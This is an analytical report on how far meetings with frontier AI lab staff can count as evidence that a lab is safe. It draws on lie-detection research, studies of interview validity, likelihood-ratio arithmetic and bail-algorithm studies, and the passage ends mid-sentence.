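# How much weight personal impressions of AI lab staff deserve as evidence of safety

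## The question and how evidence is weighed

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several of their leaders have warned that such systems could do catastrophic harm, yet people outside the labs must decide how far to trust these companies. In this report, a lab is safe if it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through what it builds, releases or lets others steal.

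Evidence about a lab's safety comes partly from documents and partly from meeting its staff. A recruit has interviews, a journalist gets a day of access, or a donor or government official tours the office and stays for lunch. The staff answer awkward questions, admit what they don't know, and worry about the same dangers as the visitor, who leaves more confident in the company. Such meetings can settle large decisions. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) identifies a casual chat with a co-founder as the moment he decided to join. How much should a meeting like that change a careful person's view of a lab's safety, compared with evidence about the lab's governance, incentives and past conduct?

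In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named a successful and careful AI lab as one of four things that could lower the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend). He thought helping labs was the trickiest of the four. He wrote that a lab can do almost unlimited harm and that its leaders can hardly give a reliable signal that it won't. Anyone who helps a lab stay competitive must therefore judge how far to trust its leaders, and Karnofsky saw no failsafe way to do so. Still, he thought the conventional wisdom of the day about which labs were the better actors was neither empty nor wildly wrong. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, ties that would more likely incline him to trust labs than to doubt them.

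### Impressions, structure and record

A personal impression is a judgment of someone's honesty, care or competence formed by meeting or talking with them. Structural evidence consists of facts about a lab that don't depend on impressions of its staff, such as who can overrule whom, who checks the work and who gains from the lab's decisions. Examples include a head of safety's power to block a release, and equity that makes a delay expensive for the people deciding on it. A lab's track record is what it has done compared with what it said it would do.

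Personal impressions and track record overlap a little. Someone who has worked beside a lab's founders for ten years has watched them make decisions, and that knowledge is closer to track record than to an impression formed in an afternoon. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast interview, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, warned listeners against basing their trust on any one pledge or governance mechanism. One alternative he offered is to compare everything a company has done with the conduct of its competitors, looking at how its people talk and, probably more important, how they have made decisions. The other is to trust no AI company, which he considers quite compatible with doing useful work on AI safety. Karnofsky said that he knows Anthropic's founders extremely well and that he is not a neutral party. But he has about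 as much personal knowledge of a lab's leaders as anyone can have, and he still ranks their decisions above their talk.

Most of what a visitor learns from talking to staff is about whether they mean what they say, though people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth. A sincere person can still be bad at the work. Someone sincere and competent can have poor judgment about which risks are serious and when to stop, and someone who also has good judgment may have no power to decide. For example, an engineer who tells a visitor that the company would never release a dangerous model may believe it and write excellent code, but misjudge what counts as dangerous and have no vote on the release.

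### From a sincere person to a safe lab

For an impression of the staff to support a belief that the lab is safe, a whole chain of claims has to hold:

1. The person one met is sincere.
2. The people who decide are sincere too.
3. Their judgment is sound.
4. They can act on it under competition.
5. All this will last.
6. People like these can solve the technical problem.

An admirable researcher at an imaginary lab sincerely tells a visiting official that the company won't release its next model until it is safe. The official could have this same conversation in each of the following cases, and in each the lab ends up releasing a dangerous model. The chief executive may say the same in public but have already promised investors a date. Or the chief executive may mean it but mistake a worrying test result for a glitch. Or the chief executive may read the result correctly, but a rival launches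 that week and the board decides it can't wait. The lab may hold the model back, but two years later the researcher and the chief executive have both left and their successors are in more of a hurry. Or everyone may stay and wait, and the model passes every test because nobody yet knows how to look for its fault.

A little arithmetic gives the scale of the problem. Someone who gave each of the six claims a 90 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones to hold, would have to give the whole chain about 53 percent. Becoming completely certain that the researcher is sincere would raise that to 59 percent and no further. (The figures are invented, and a lab can be safe by other routes. Strict regulation might hold a cynical company to a high standard, or the technical problem might turn out to be easy.)

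People inside the labs have doubts about the later claims as well. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was joining the company to help design the character of its model, Claude. He grants that Anthropic's leaders and employees have good intentions, but he sees a serious risk that Anthropic will cause, or help cause, human extinction or a complete loss of human control over the future.

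His reasons concern several points along the chain. On judgment, Carlsmith believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. If so, sincere colleagues disagree about the size of the danger, so some of them must be wrong, even though a visitor might like them all equally. On competition, he thinks Anthropic may at some point have a duty to drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial momentum. On the technical problem, he says neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The most promising plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us.

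How much good intentions are worth could depend entirely on how hard the safety problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches, since caring about safety and running good operations would then be most of what a lab needs. If the problems are much harder than that, the outlook is grim for everyone. A visitor can't learn how hard the problems are by meeting the staff.

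A visitor to a lab meets its current staff under current temptations, so the impression they form may not hold later. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that Anthropic was managing both to compete at the frontier and to put safety first, but that this might not last. By November 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a trillion-dollar public company that was losing allies who had helped build it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem in international relations, namely how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is "type shift", in which the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay, so a signal that was accurate when sent may mislead later. Another is "power shift", in which conduct under today's constraints may reveal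 little about conduct once AI has removed them. The paper is about governments, but both problems seem likely to apply to companies too.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A personal impression still has some value as evidence. Working out how much requires two ideas from probability theory, both of which the example of a second-hand car can illustrate.

Suppose a buyer is considering a car model known for gearbox trouble. Of every 100 on the market, 80 are sound and 20 have a failing gearbox. Those proportions are the base rate, which is how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case. A buyer who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given car is sound at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1.

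Now the buyer takes a short test drive and the car runs smoothly. Suppose that 90 percent of sound cars do so, and 60 percent of failing ones too, because the fault tends to show only on long journeys. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The rule for using it is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

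So the odds that the car is sound rise from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. Counting cars gives the same answer, since 72 of the sound cars and 12 of the failing ones run smoothly, and 72 is about 86 percent of 84. The smooth drive is some evidence that the car is sound, but less than the buyer's enjoyment of it might suggest. A mechanic's inspection that 90 percent of sound cars pass, but only 10 percent of failing ones, has a likelihood ratio of 9. Without any test drive, passing it would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. Gleaming paint, if equally common on sound and failing cars, has a ratio of 1 and should not change the buyer's estimate.

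The base rate matters just as much. If half the cars on the market had failing gearboxes, the same smooth drive would raise the buyer's confidence that the gearbox is sound from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

A safe lab would have honest, worried staff, but how often an unsafe lab would have them too depends on how labs become unsafe. If the usual cause were liars, meeting people who seemed honest would be some evidence of safety, at least to the extent that visitors can spot a liar. If the usual causes are misjudgment, competition, turnover and unsolved technical problems, sincere people will be almost as common at unsafe labs as at safe ones, and meeting them will be little evidence of safety. Karnofsky found lab leaders hard to read in 2023 for a similar reason. He observed that until AI systems become truly dangerous, there is nearly always a case for moving fast and raising money now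 in order to do good later. Careful and reckless leaders will both make that case, so hearing it does very little to distinguish them.

The ratio also depends on the claim. One long conversation may be good evidence that a researcher is very worried about engineered pandemics but poor evidence that the researcher's employer is safe.

Nobody can work out a base rate for frontier labs by counting cases, as the buyer does with cars, because there are only a handful of labs and we don't yet know how they will turn out. A starting estimate has to come from looser comparisons, such as other companies that handled dangerous technology under commercial pressure, and reasonable people will choose different comparisons.

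### Selection effects and costly signals

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or cases one sees have already been filtered. If a dealer chooses which car a buyer test-drives, a smooth drive is almost no evidence about the rest of the stock, because any dealer with a few good cars can arrange one. Labs likewise have a say in whom visitors meet, and employees who lost faith in the lab may have left. Hiring is also a filter. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic absorbs too much of the talent in AI safety, and Karnofsky says that many of its best people are there because they want to do the extra work that safety requires. A visitor to such a company will meet sincerely worried people whether or not its decisions turn out well. Their presence is still some evidence about the lab, because they could have worked elsewhere. Carlsmith says that he feels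 more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some competitors because of its attitude to safety. This supports ranking one lab above another much more than it supports calling either of them safe.

A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for anyone who lacked the quality it is meant to show. A seller who offers to pay for every gearbox repair over the next two years will lose little if the car is sound and a lot if it isn't. Sellers of bad cars will therefore seldom make the offer, which gives it a high likelihood ratio. Saying that the car is reliable is equally easy for sellers of good and bad cars. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in an October 2023 report, shifting the emphasis slightly to the political, reputational or monetary losses the sender would suffer by backing down. Examples include public commitments that would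 be embarrassing to break, upfront investment in testing facilities, continuing payments for verification, and work on models whose reasoning people can interpret, where the sender may later recover the upfront cost.

Public promises are the easiest of these to make. Patell and Guest explain that they fail when breaking the promise would gain an actor more than the lost reputation is worth, because an actor with bad intentions can then make the promise and wait for the right moment to break it.

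Real signals are also harder to interpret than warranties. In an October 2026 exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin with a list of safety measures that had cost the company commercially, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, support for a Californian AI safety law, and a delay to its Mythos model. Calvin's own list had included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy without the earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures Amodei listed had substantial costs, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act. Where that is so, a less careful company in the same position would have done much the same, so the measure does little to show that Anthropic is more careful.

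## Experiments on telling lies from truth

Psychologists have been testing how well people can tell lies from truth since the 1940s. In hundreds of experiments, some people lie or tell the truth and others try to say which. The results allow a rough estimate of how strongly the apparent honesty of a frontier lab's staff counts as evidence when a visitor has little else to go on.

### The standard experiment

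Researchers first collect statements that they know to be true or false. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, for example, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) filmed 14 people who each described one bad experience they had really had, such as an accident or a crime, and one they had made up. The research assistants knew the speakers, so they could confirm which story was true. Each of 246 judges then watched, heard or read eight stories, half of them invented, and had to call each one truthful or deceptive.

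In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Bond and DePaulo pooled the English-language studies of this kind that they could find, covering 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 judges assessed 16 messages, each 52 seconds long and from a different person. The judges were mostly college students who had never met the speakers. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that gave judges training or a polygraph. In nearly all the studies, half of the messages were lies, so random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

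The judges correctly told lies from truth 54 percent of the time on average. The best group in any study averaged 73 percent and the worst 31, but fewer than one group in seven did better than 60. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance, because the extreme results come from small studies and the large studies cluster near the average.

Judges correctly classified 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the false ones. This gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

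Bond and DePaulo don't regard people's ability to tell lies from truth as negligible. By a standard measure of effect size, it is larger than about 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study. But that measure compares the gap between truths and lies with the variation among judges, so a small gap can produce a sizable effect if judges vary little. The accuracy percentages are more useful for deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

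### How much "seems honest" is worth

Judges accepted 61 percent of truths and 53 percent of lies, so a verdict of "honest" is about 1.15 times as likely when the speaker is telling the truth as when the speaker is lying (a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53).

Suppose a visitor is 70 percent confident before a meeting (odds of 2.33 to 1) that a lab's head of safety will be honest about how the company tests its models. If the head of safety seems honest, multiplying those odds by 1.15 gives about 2.7 to 1, so the visitor's confidence should rise to about 73 percent. If the head of safety seems dishonest, the ratio is 0.39 / 0.47, or 0.83, and confidence should fall to about 66 percent. Neither shift gives the visitor much reason to change plans.

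Having more meetings would probably not make up for this, because a visitor's impressions of the same person are far from independent. If they were independent, five impressions with a ratio of 1.15 would together double the odds and take the visitor from 70 percent to about 82. But the communication researcher Timothy Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, reports large and consistent differences in how honest people seem, which depend on a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions and have little to do with how honest people are. A head of safety with an honest manner will probably strike all five visitors as honest, or the same visitor five times, so the later impressions will add very little.

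### Experience, confidence and meeting in person

The ratio of 1.15 is an average, and a visitor's confidence in an impression is not a good reason to give it more weight. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) combined 18 samples of judges who had also said how sure they were. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was .04, too small to distinguish from zero. Judges felt more confident when they thought someone was telling the truth, whether or not the person was, and when they were closer to the person. A visitor who gets on well with the staff should therefore expect to feel surer of their honesty without being any better at judging it.

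Professional experience hardly helps either. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which lay people and experts, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and job interviewers, had judged the same messages. The experts did slightly worse, by a fortieth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. Across the wider literature, experts were somewhat more suspicious than others, calling 52 percent of messages true rather than 56 percent, but they still got fewer than 55 percent right.

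In a 2008 analysis of 247 samples, the same two psychologists found that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. People do differ in how inclined they are to believe others, but *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication study in which more trusting people believed more statements without being any more or less accurate. So an official who has spent thirty years judging people has no special claim to know from the manner of a lab's leaders whether they are telling the truth.

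Most judges in these experiments watched recordings, whereas visitors to a lab talk to people. In 11 studies that compared the two directly, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy. In the studies that also measured belief, people judged someone they were talking to as more truthful than onlookers did. Across the whole literature, judges who talked to the speaker called 65 percent of messages true and got 52 percent right. With equal numbers of truths and lies, those averages imply that they believed about 68 percent of truths and 63 percent of lies, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07. This figure is rough because few studies had judges take part in the conversation, but there is no sign that meeting someone in person makes an impression more reliable.

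### Why liars are hard to spot

People may do so poorly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to look for. Better training would help in the first case but do little in the second.

People plausibly look for the wrong signs of lying, because their stated beliefs about it are often false. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, but avoiding eye contact is not a valid sign of lying.

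Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to decide between the explanations. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed this model to study how people judge things they can't observe directly. People judge whether someone is lying from behaviour, much as a doctor who can't see a tumour judges from symptoms. For each behaviour, or cue, researchers can measure how strongly it is associated with actual lying and how strongly it leads judges to suspect lying. If people rely on the wrong cues, the two sets of measurements should be only weakly correlated.

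The cues that made judges suspect lying were closely related to the cues that accompanied actual lying. Across 57 cues, the correlation between the two sets was .59, and it rose to .72 when Hartwig and Bond compared cues within the same studies. People's judgments seem to be better than their stated theories. Many people say they look for eye contact, but it had a correlation of only −.15 with judgments of lying. But the cues were weak, with an average correlation of .25 with judges' suspicions and .09 with actual lying.

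Hartwig and Bond then split accuracy into three parts, using studies that had predicted lying, or judgments of lying, from several cues at once:

accuracy = how well cues predict lying × how well cues predict judgments × how well the two predictions match

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Judges' decisions correlated with the truth at .21. Even the best statistical formula combining the measured cues would predict lying only modestly well, with a correlation of .36. Judges responded to those cues fairly consistently, but not perfectly (.63), and combined them in nearly the same way as the formula would (.93). A judge who used the cues with perfect consistency and the right weights would raise the .63 and .93 to 1, but would still reach a correlation of only .36. In 249 studies of human judgment on other subjects, the average accuracy was .56 and cues predicted the right answer with a correlation of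 .80.

The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond had to infer it. They divided .21 by the other two figures, assuming that what the cues don't explain about lying is unrelated to what they don't explain about judgments. If the two are as related as is usual in other fields, the figure falls to between .73 and .86. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, objects more broadly that cues come in bundles, so a lens model that treats them as independent may violate its own statistical assumptions. But correcting the .93 would not make the cues more informative, and weak cues appear to be the main limit on people's accuracy.

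Of all the cues in the analysis, apparent competence was most strongly correlated with judgments of honesty. People who seemed competent were much less likely to be suspected of lying (a correlation of −.59), but seeming competent had almost no relation to whether they were lying (−.02, from only three studies of 90 people). This matters particularly for frontier labs, because they hire very able people and a visitor may well mistake some of that ability for candour.

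If the cues are weak, learning about them shouldn't help much, and the 2026 experiment supports this. Before judging the stories, participants said which of 17 features of a statement, such as inconsistencies or the amount of detail, they thought distinguished liars from truth-tellers. Those with more accurate beliefs believed true stories slightly more, with a correlation of .14. For invented stories, the correlation was .01. Bogaard and colleagues also found no significant difference between watching the stories, listening to them and reading transcripts.

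### Truth-default theory and the mix of lies and truths

Levine explains truth bias with truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them, without even considering that it might be a lie, unless something triggers suspicion. He first saw how robust this bias was as a graduate student, when he and a colleague made some judges highly suspicious and found that even they leaned towards belief. For years he attributed the bias to lazy or faulty thinking, but he now considers it useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. The drawback is that people are occasionally easy to deceive.

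The psychologist Street offers a rival account, in which people adapt sensibly to having little information about who is lying, rather than simply falling back on a default. The two accounts disagree about how people make these judgments, but on both, someone's behaviour usually gives little information about whether they are lying.

Levine thinks accuracy is so consistently just above chance because a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while most of the rest lie well enough that judges can only guess. If so, an impression of honesty mainly rules out that the person is a very bad liar. It would be even weaker evidence about a chief executive who has spent years persuading investors, since very bad liars are presumably rare in such jobs.

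Because people believe too readily, they are better at recognising truths than lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. A judge's overall score therefore depends on how many lies there are to judge. He and his colleague Hee Sun Park expressed this in a simple formula:

overall accuracy = accuracy on truths × share of truths + accuracy on lies × share of lies

With Bond and DePaulo's figures and an even mix of truths and lies, this gives 54 percent. The same judges would score 60 percent if nine statements in ten were true, and 49 percent if nine in ten were lies. The famous 54 percent therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice to use an even mix, as most experiments do. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this problem.

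The correction makes people look better at the task in everyday life, where lies are fairly rare, but it does little for a visitor trying to decide whom to trust. If 90 percent of statements were true, someone who believed every statement would be right 90 percent of the time without being able to tell lies from truths at all. The likelihood ratio depends on the percentages of truths and lies that people believe, so if those stay the same, it stays at 1.15 however common lies are. A visitor who starts out 90 percent sure that a statement is true and finds the speaker convincing should end up about 91 percent sure.

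The mix of lies and truths may also depend on the listener. Bond and DePaulo note that liars who can choose where to lie should favour places where people are trusting. They also suspect that experiments understate truth bias, because judges must consider whether each statement is a lie, which people rarely do in ordinary conversation. A visitor who never considers whether staff are lying may believe nearly everything they say, true or false, and an impression formed that way has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

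### Objections to the experiments

Critics have long complained that the lies in these experiments are not much like the lies that matter. The speakers usually have little to lose if judges disbelieve them. They lie because the experimenter told them to, so they have no reason to feel guilty. The judges don't know them, see them for under a minute, and often can't ask them anything.

Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence on whether higher stakes make lies easier to detect. In 20 studies that compared motivated with unmotivated speakers, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers had a reason to want to be believed. Comparisons between studies showed no such advantage, but they did show that motivated speakers looked less honest even when they were telling the truth. A nervous researcher who badly wants to convince a sceptical official may therefore make a worse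 impression than a relaxed colleague who is lying. Other researchers have studied more serious lies, including those of murderers and of suspects under interrogation. According to Bond and DePaulo, accuracy stayed within a few points of 50 percent for high-stakes lies and for lies that no experimenter had authorised.

Using sanctioned lies could bias the results in either direction. People who have permission to lie may not show signs of guilt that a judge could otherwise notice. But experimenters make everyone lie, including people who hate doing it, whereas Levine finds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies outside the laboratory. Anyone who lies to a visitor may therefore be more practised than the average volunteer.

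Knowing the speaker slightly helps a little. Judges who had briefly seen or heard the person beforehand got 56 percent right, compared with 52 percent for those who hadn't. But Vrij (2004) finds no real support for the idea that lies are easier to detect in friends or lovers than in strangers. As people grow closer, they become more confident that they can detect each other's lies and also more inclined to believe each other. Long acquaintance with a lab's founders does, however, add knowledge of their track record.

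The complaint that judges have too passive a role is harder to answer. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports on work by Levine and his team, who argue that nearly all earlier studies had people watch for telltale signs, whereas real interrogators ask strategic questions. Bond and DePaulo had a similar reservation about their own evidence, since judges must decide on the spot, usually without knowing what the speaker stands to gain and with no chance to ask anyone else. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of what a visitor can learn from someone's manner, but a much poorer idea of what a well-prepared visitor could learn by other means.

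### What improves accuracy

People are better at telling lies from truth when they compare what someone says with what they already know. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* lists familiarity with the situation and information about its context among the factors that improve accuracy. Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanour altogether and to investigate before they interview, since someone who knows the background can ask better questions and understand the answers. Good questions produce details that the interviewer can check. If the interviewer can't check a detail yet, they should judge how plausible it is and revise that judgment as they learn more.

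Methods that systematically score the content of a statement can also beat unaided judgment. Bogaard and colleagues mention average success rates that sometimes reach about 70 percent. A method that was right 70 percent of the time on both truths and lies would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If it judged a statement honest, a 70 percent belief that the statement was honest would rise by about 14 points, to 84 percent, compared with three points when the speaker seems honest.

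A visitor to a lab might follow Levine's advice by first reading the published report on a model's safety tests. The visitor could then ask staff how many days the outside testers had with the model and whether it changed after they finished, and later ask the testers the same questions. To use made-up numbers, suppose that 95 percent of honest answers would agree with the testers' account but only 20 percent of dishonest ones would. Agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and would raise the visitor's confidence in the answer from 70 percent to about 92 percent. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the testers, and the visitor could have got much of it by email.

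Levine describes a "probing effect", in which hearing someone answer questions makes people more likely to believe the answers but no better at telling whether they are true. An audience that watches a lab's chief executive take hostile questions on stage may therefore come away reassured for no good reason. Questions help listeners detect lies only if an honest and a dishonest speaker would answer them differently, or if the answers lead to something the listener can verify.

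Research on fraud gives some support to learning the background first. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* summarises a survey in which people who had nearly fallen victim to fraud said that knowing about fraud had protected them about half the time. Victims thought they might have escaped by seeking more information or paying more attention. These are people's own explanations after the event, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

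Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching the liar. In a 2002 study, Park, Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and say how they had found out. The students seldom mentioned anything the liar had done while lying. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days, weeks or even months later. Sanchez calls the study seminal and uses it to argue that in real life people detect deception from information other than behaviour.

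Students could recall only the lies they had eventually discovered, which is a selection effect. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* cites studies suggesting that most everyday deceptions are never discovered. The lies students missed may well have been more skilful, or harder to check, than the ones they caught. So a visitor who has never caught anyone at a lab in a lie can't conclude much from that, especially after a single afternoon.

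### Sincere people who are wrong

All of these methods are designed to detect dishonesty, but a lab's staff can mislead a visitor while being honest. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* gives the example of a politician who believes a patently false statement. The politician isn't lying, but a fact-checker can still show that the statement is wrong.

A visitor with a perfect lie detector could learn what a lab's head of safety believes about the company's tests, but not whether the tests work. Outside evidence could reveal some mistaken beliefs, such as that the team ran a test it actually skipped, but it can't yet settle whether the tests would catch a danger nobody has seen before.

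## Studies of predicting conduct from a meeting

A visitor may correctly judge that a lab's chief executive is telling the truth about their current intentions and still not know whether the executive will hold back a profitable model next year, because honest people are often wrong about what they will do. Employers, universities and courts also predict people's conduct, frequently after meeting them, and often find out later how they behaved. Researchers have used these decisions, along with some experiments, to test how much meeting a person improves the predictions.

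### Predicting grades from an interview

An unstructured interview is a conversation used to judge a person, without fixed questions or scoring. Most conversations during a lab visit fit this description. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether such conversations improve predictions.

The experimenters paid 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, subject and courses. Before predicting, they also learned the student's average from all earlier semesters, which the experimenters said was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most of the interviewers also predicted the average of a student they had not met, using the same sort of background information.

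When interviewers predicted the grades of students they had met, their predictions had a correlation of .31 with the actual grades. When they predicted the grades of students they hadn't met, the correlation was .61. Using each student's earlier grade average as the prediction, which the interviewers already had, would have given .65.

Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, people's tendency to give good evidence less weight when uninformative detail is added to it. An interviewer picks up dozens of details in twenty minutes of talk. The student may seem organised, play in a band or complain about a professor. Few of these details have much to do with grades, but an interviewer who gives each a little weight ends up giving less to the student's earlier average.

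In another part of the experiment, some interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers. Halfway through, without telling them, the interviewee began answering at random, based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the interviewee said yes, and otherwise no. The interviewee would answer yes to "Do you study every day?" and no to "Do you study at weekends?", regardless of their actual study habits.

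The partly random interviews went much like the others, though some interviewees had worried that the conversation would break down. Predictions correlated .42 with actual grades after a partly random interview, .20 after truthful yes-or-no answers and .29 after a normal conversation, but these differences could easily be chance. The interviewers did not feel that they had learned less from random answers. On a four-point scale, their average agreement that the interview had given them valuable information was 3.31 after random answers, 3.00 after truthful ones and 3.12 after a normal conversation.

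Dana and colleagues use the term "sensemaking" for people's ability to build a coherent picture of someone from almost anything the person says. They give the example of a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying composed after arriving 25 minutes late. She had the wrong time and thought she was early. The panel never asked about it, and could just as well have decided she was arrogant.

In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. When they were told afterwards that half of the recordings contained random answers, they recognised 29 of the 32 truthful interviews but also judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be truthful. Watching an interview did not make predictions worse this time. Predictions had a correlation of .28 with actual grades after an interview and .26 without one. Earlier grades were much less predictive for this group of students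 (.37), so there was less good evidence to dilute. When Dana and colleagues pooled the two studies, access to an interview was still associated with worse predictions.

The researchers then described the methods to another 169 students and asked which would produce the most accurate predictions. Fifty-seven percent ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

The first study used amateur interviewers and only five interviewees. Few real decisions come with a predictor as good as earlier grades, and no comparable number exists for a frontier lab. Dilution is therefore mainly a danger for well-informed visitors, such as an official who has read years of a lab's safety reports and then gives them less weight after a pleasant lunch. A visitor who knew nothing beforehand has little information to dilute, but is just as capable of finding meaning in noise.

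### How well job interviews predict performance

Employers seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. The University of Texas Medical School at Houston did find out, because in 1979 the state legislature forced it to admit 50 more applicants after it had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues recount that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, there were no meaningful differences in dropout, academic or clinical performance, or honours between this group and the applicants the school had preferred.

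Psychologists have combined hundreds of studies that compare interview ratings with later or current job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the average correlation at .19 for unstructured interviews and .42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers. Structured interviews had the highest average of all the selection methods they compared. Correlations for both types of interview vary widely. In most settings, the correlation for unstructured interviews lies between zero and .40.

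The standard summary from 1998 had given .38 and .51. The estimates fell partly because researchers disputed how to correct for range restriction. If an employer hires only people who interview well, researchers can compare good interviewees only with one another, which hides some of the interview's predictive power. Earlier researchers raised their correlations to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argue that these researchers applied a large correction to many studies of existing employees that had little range restriction.

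Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading because it compares some corrected figures with other, uncorrected ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these complaints are unrelated to the principle their critics were attacking. Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025) arrived at an estimate for unstructured interviews between the old and new figures. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), they found that interviews explain about 9 percent of the variation in job performance, a correlation of .30.

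This dispute matters more to employers than to someone deciding whether to trust a lab. If interview ratings and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .19 means that a candidate in the top half on the interview has a 56 percent chance of being in the top half on the job, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The older figure of .38 would raise the ratio to about 1.7, and the .42 for structured interviews would raise it to about 1.8. Even 1.8 is modest, and few visitors bring the planned questions and scoring sheet that a structured interview requires.

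These correlations may also overstate how well interviews test character. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, point out that likability can raise both an interview rating and a later performance rating, so the two may agree partly because the interviewer and the boss both like the person. Interviews designed to measure integrity don't seem to do it well. *The construct validity of behavior description interviews* (2004) studied candidates for customer service manager jobs and found that the questions meant to assess integrity were largely unrelated to established written measures of it.

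Some candidates are also better than others at working out what an interviewer is looking for. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues measured this ability in mock interviews and found that people who scored higher on it did better in the interviews and got higher ratings from their supervisors at work. The skill is useful, but it is different from honesty or caution. An able researcher can easily tell what an official worried about catastrophe would like to hear, and may sincerely dwell on the parts of the job that match.

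### Bail judges and statistical rules

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based largely on how likely the defendant is to return to court and stay out of trouble. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the decisions of New York City judges, who saw the defendants, with those of an algorithm that knew only each defendant's age, charge and criminal record.

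The comparison is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. A judge might have jailed someone after noticing something alarming in the courtroom that the file didn't show, and if the algorithm would have released that person, its mistake would never be discovered. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of these to jail until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge. Since the lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, any difference in the results came from the choice of whom to jail.

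In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could cut crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could also improve other outcomes judges may care about, such as violent offences and racial disparities.

Judges who have both the defendant in the room and an algorithm's advice can do worse than the algorithm alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city on the US east coast where judges saw a recommendation and could override it. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, and nearly 70 percent of judges would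 have done at least as well by overriding at random.

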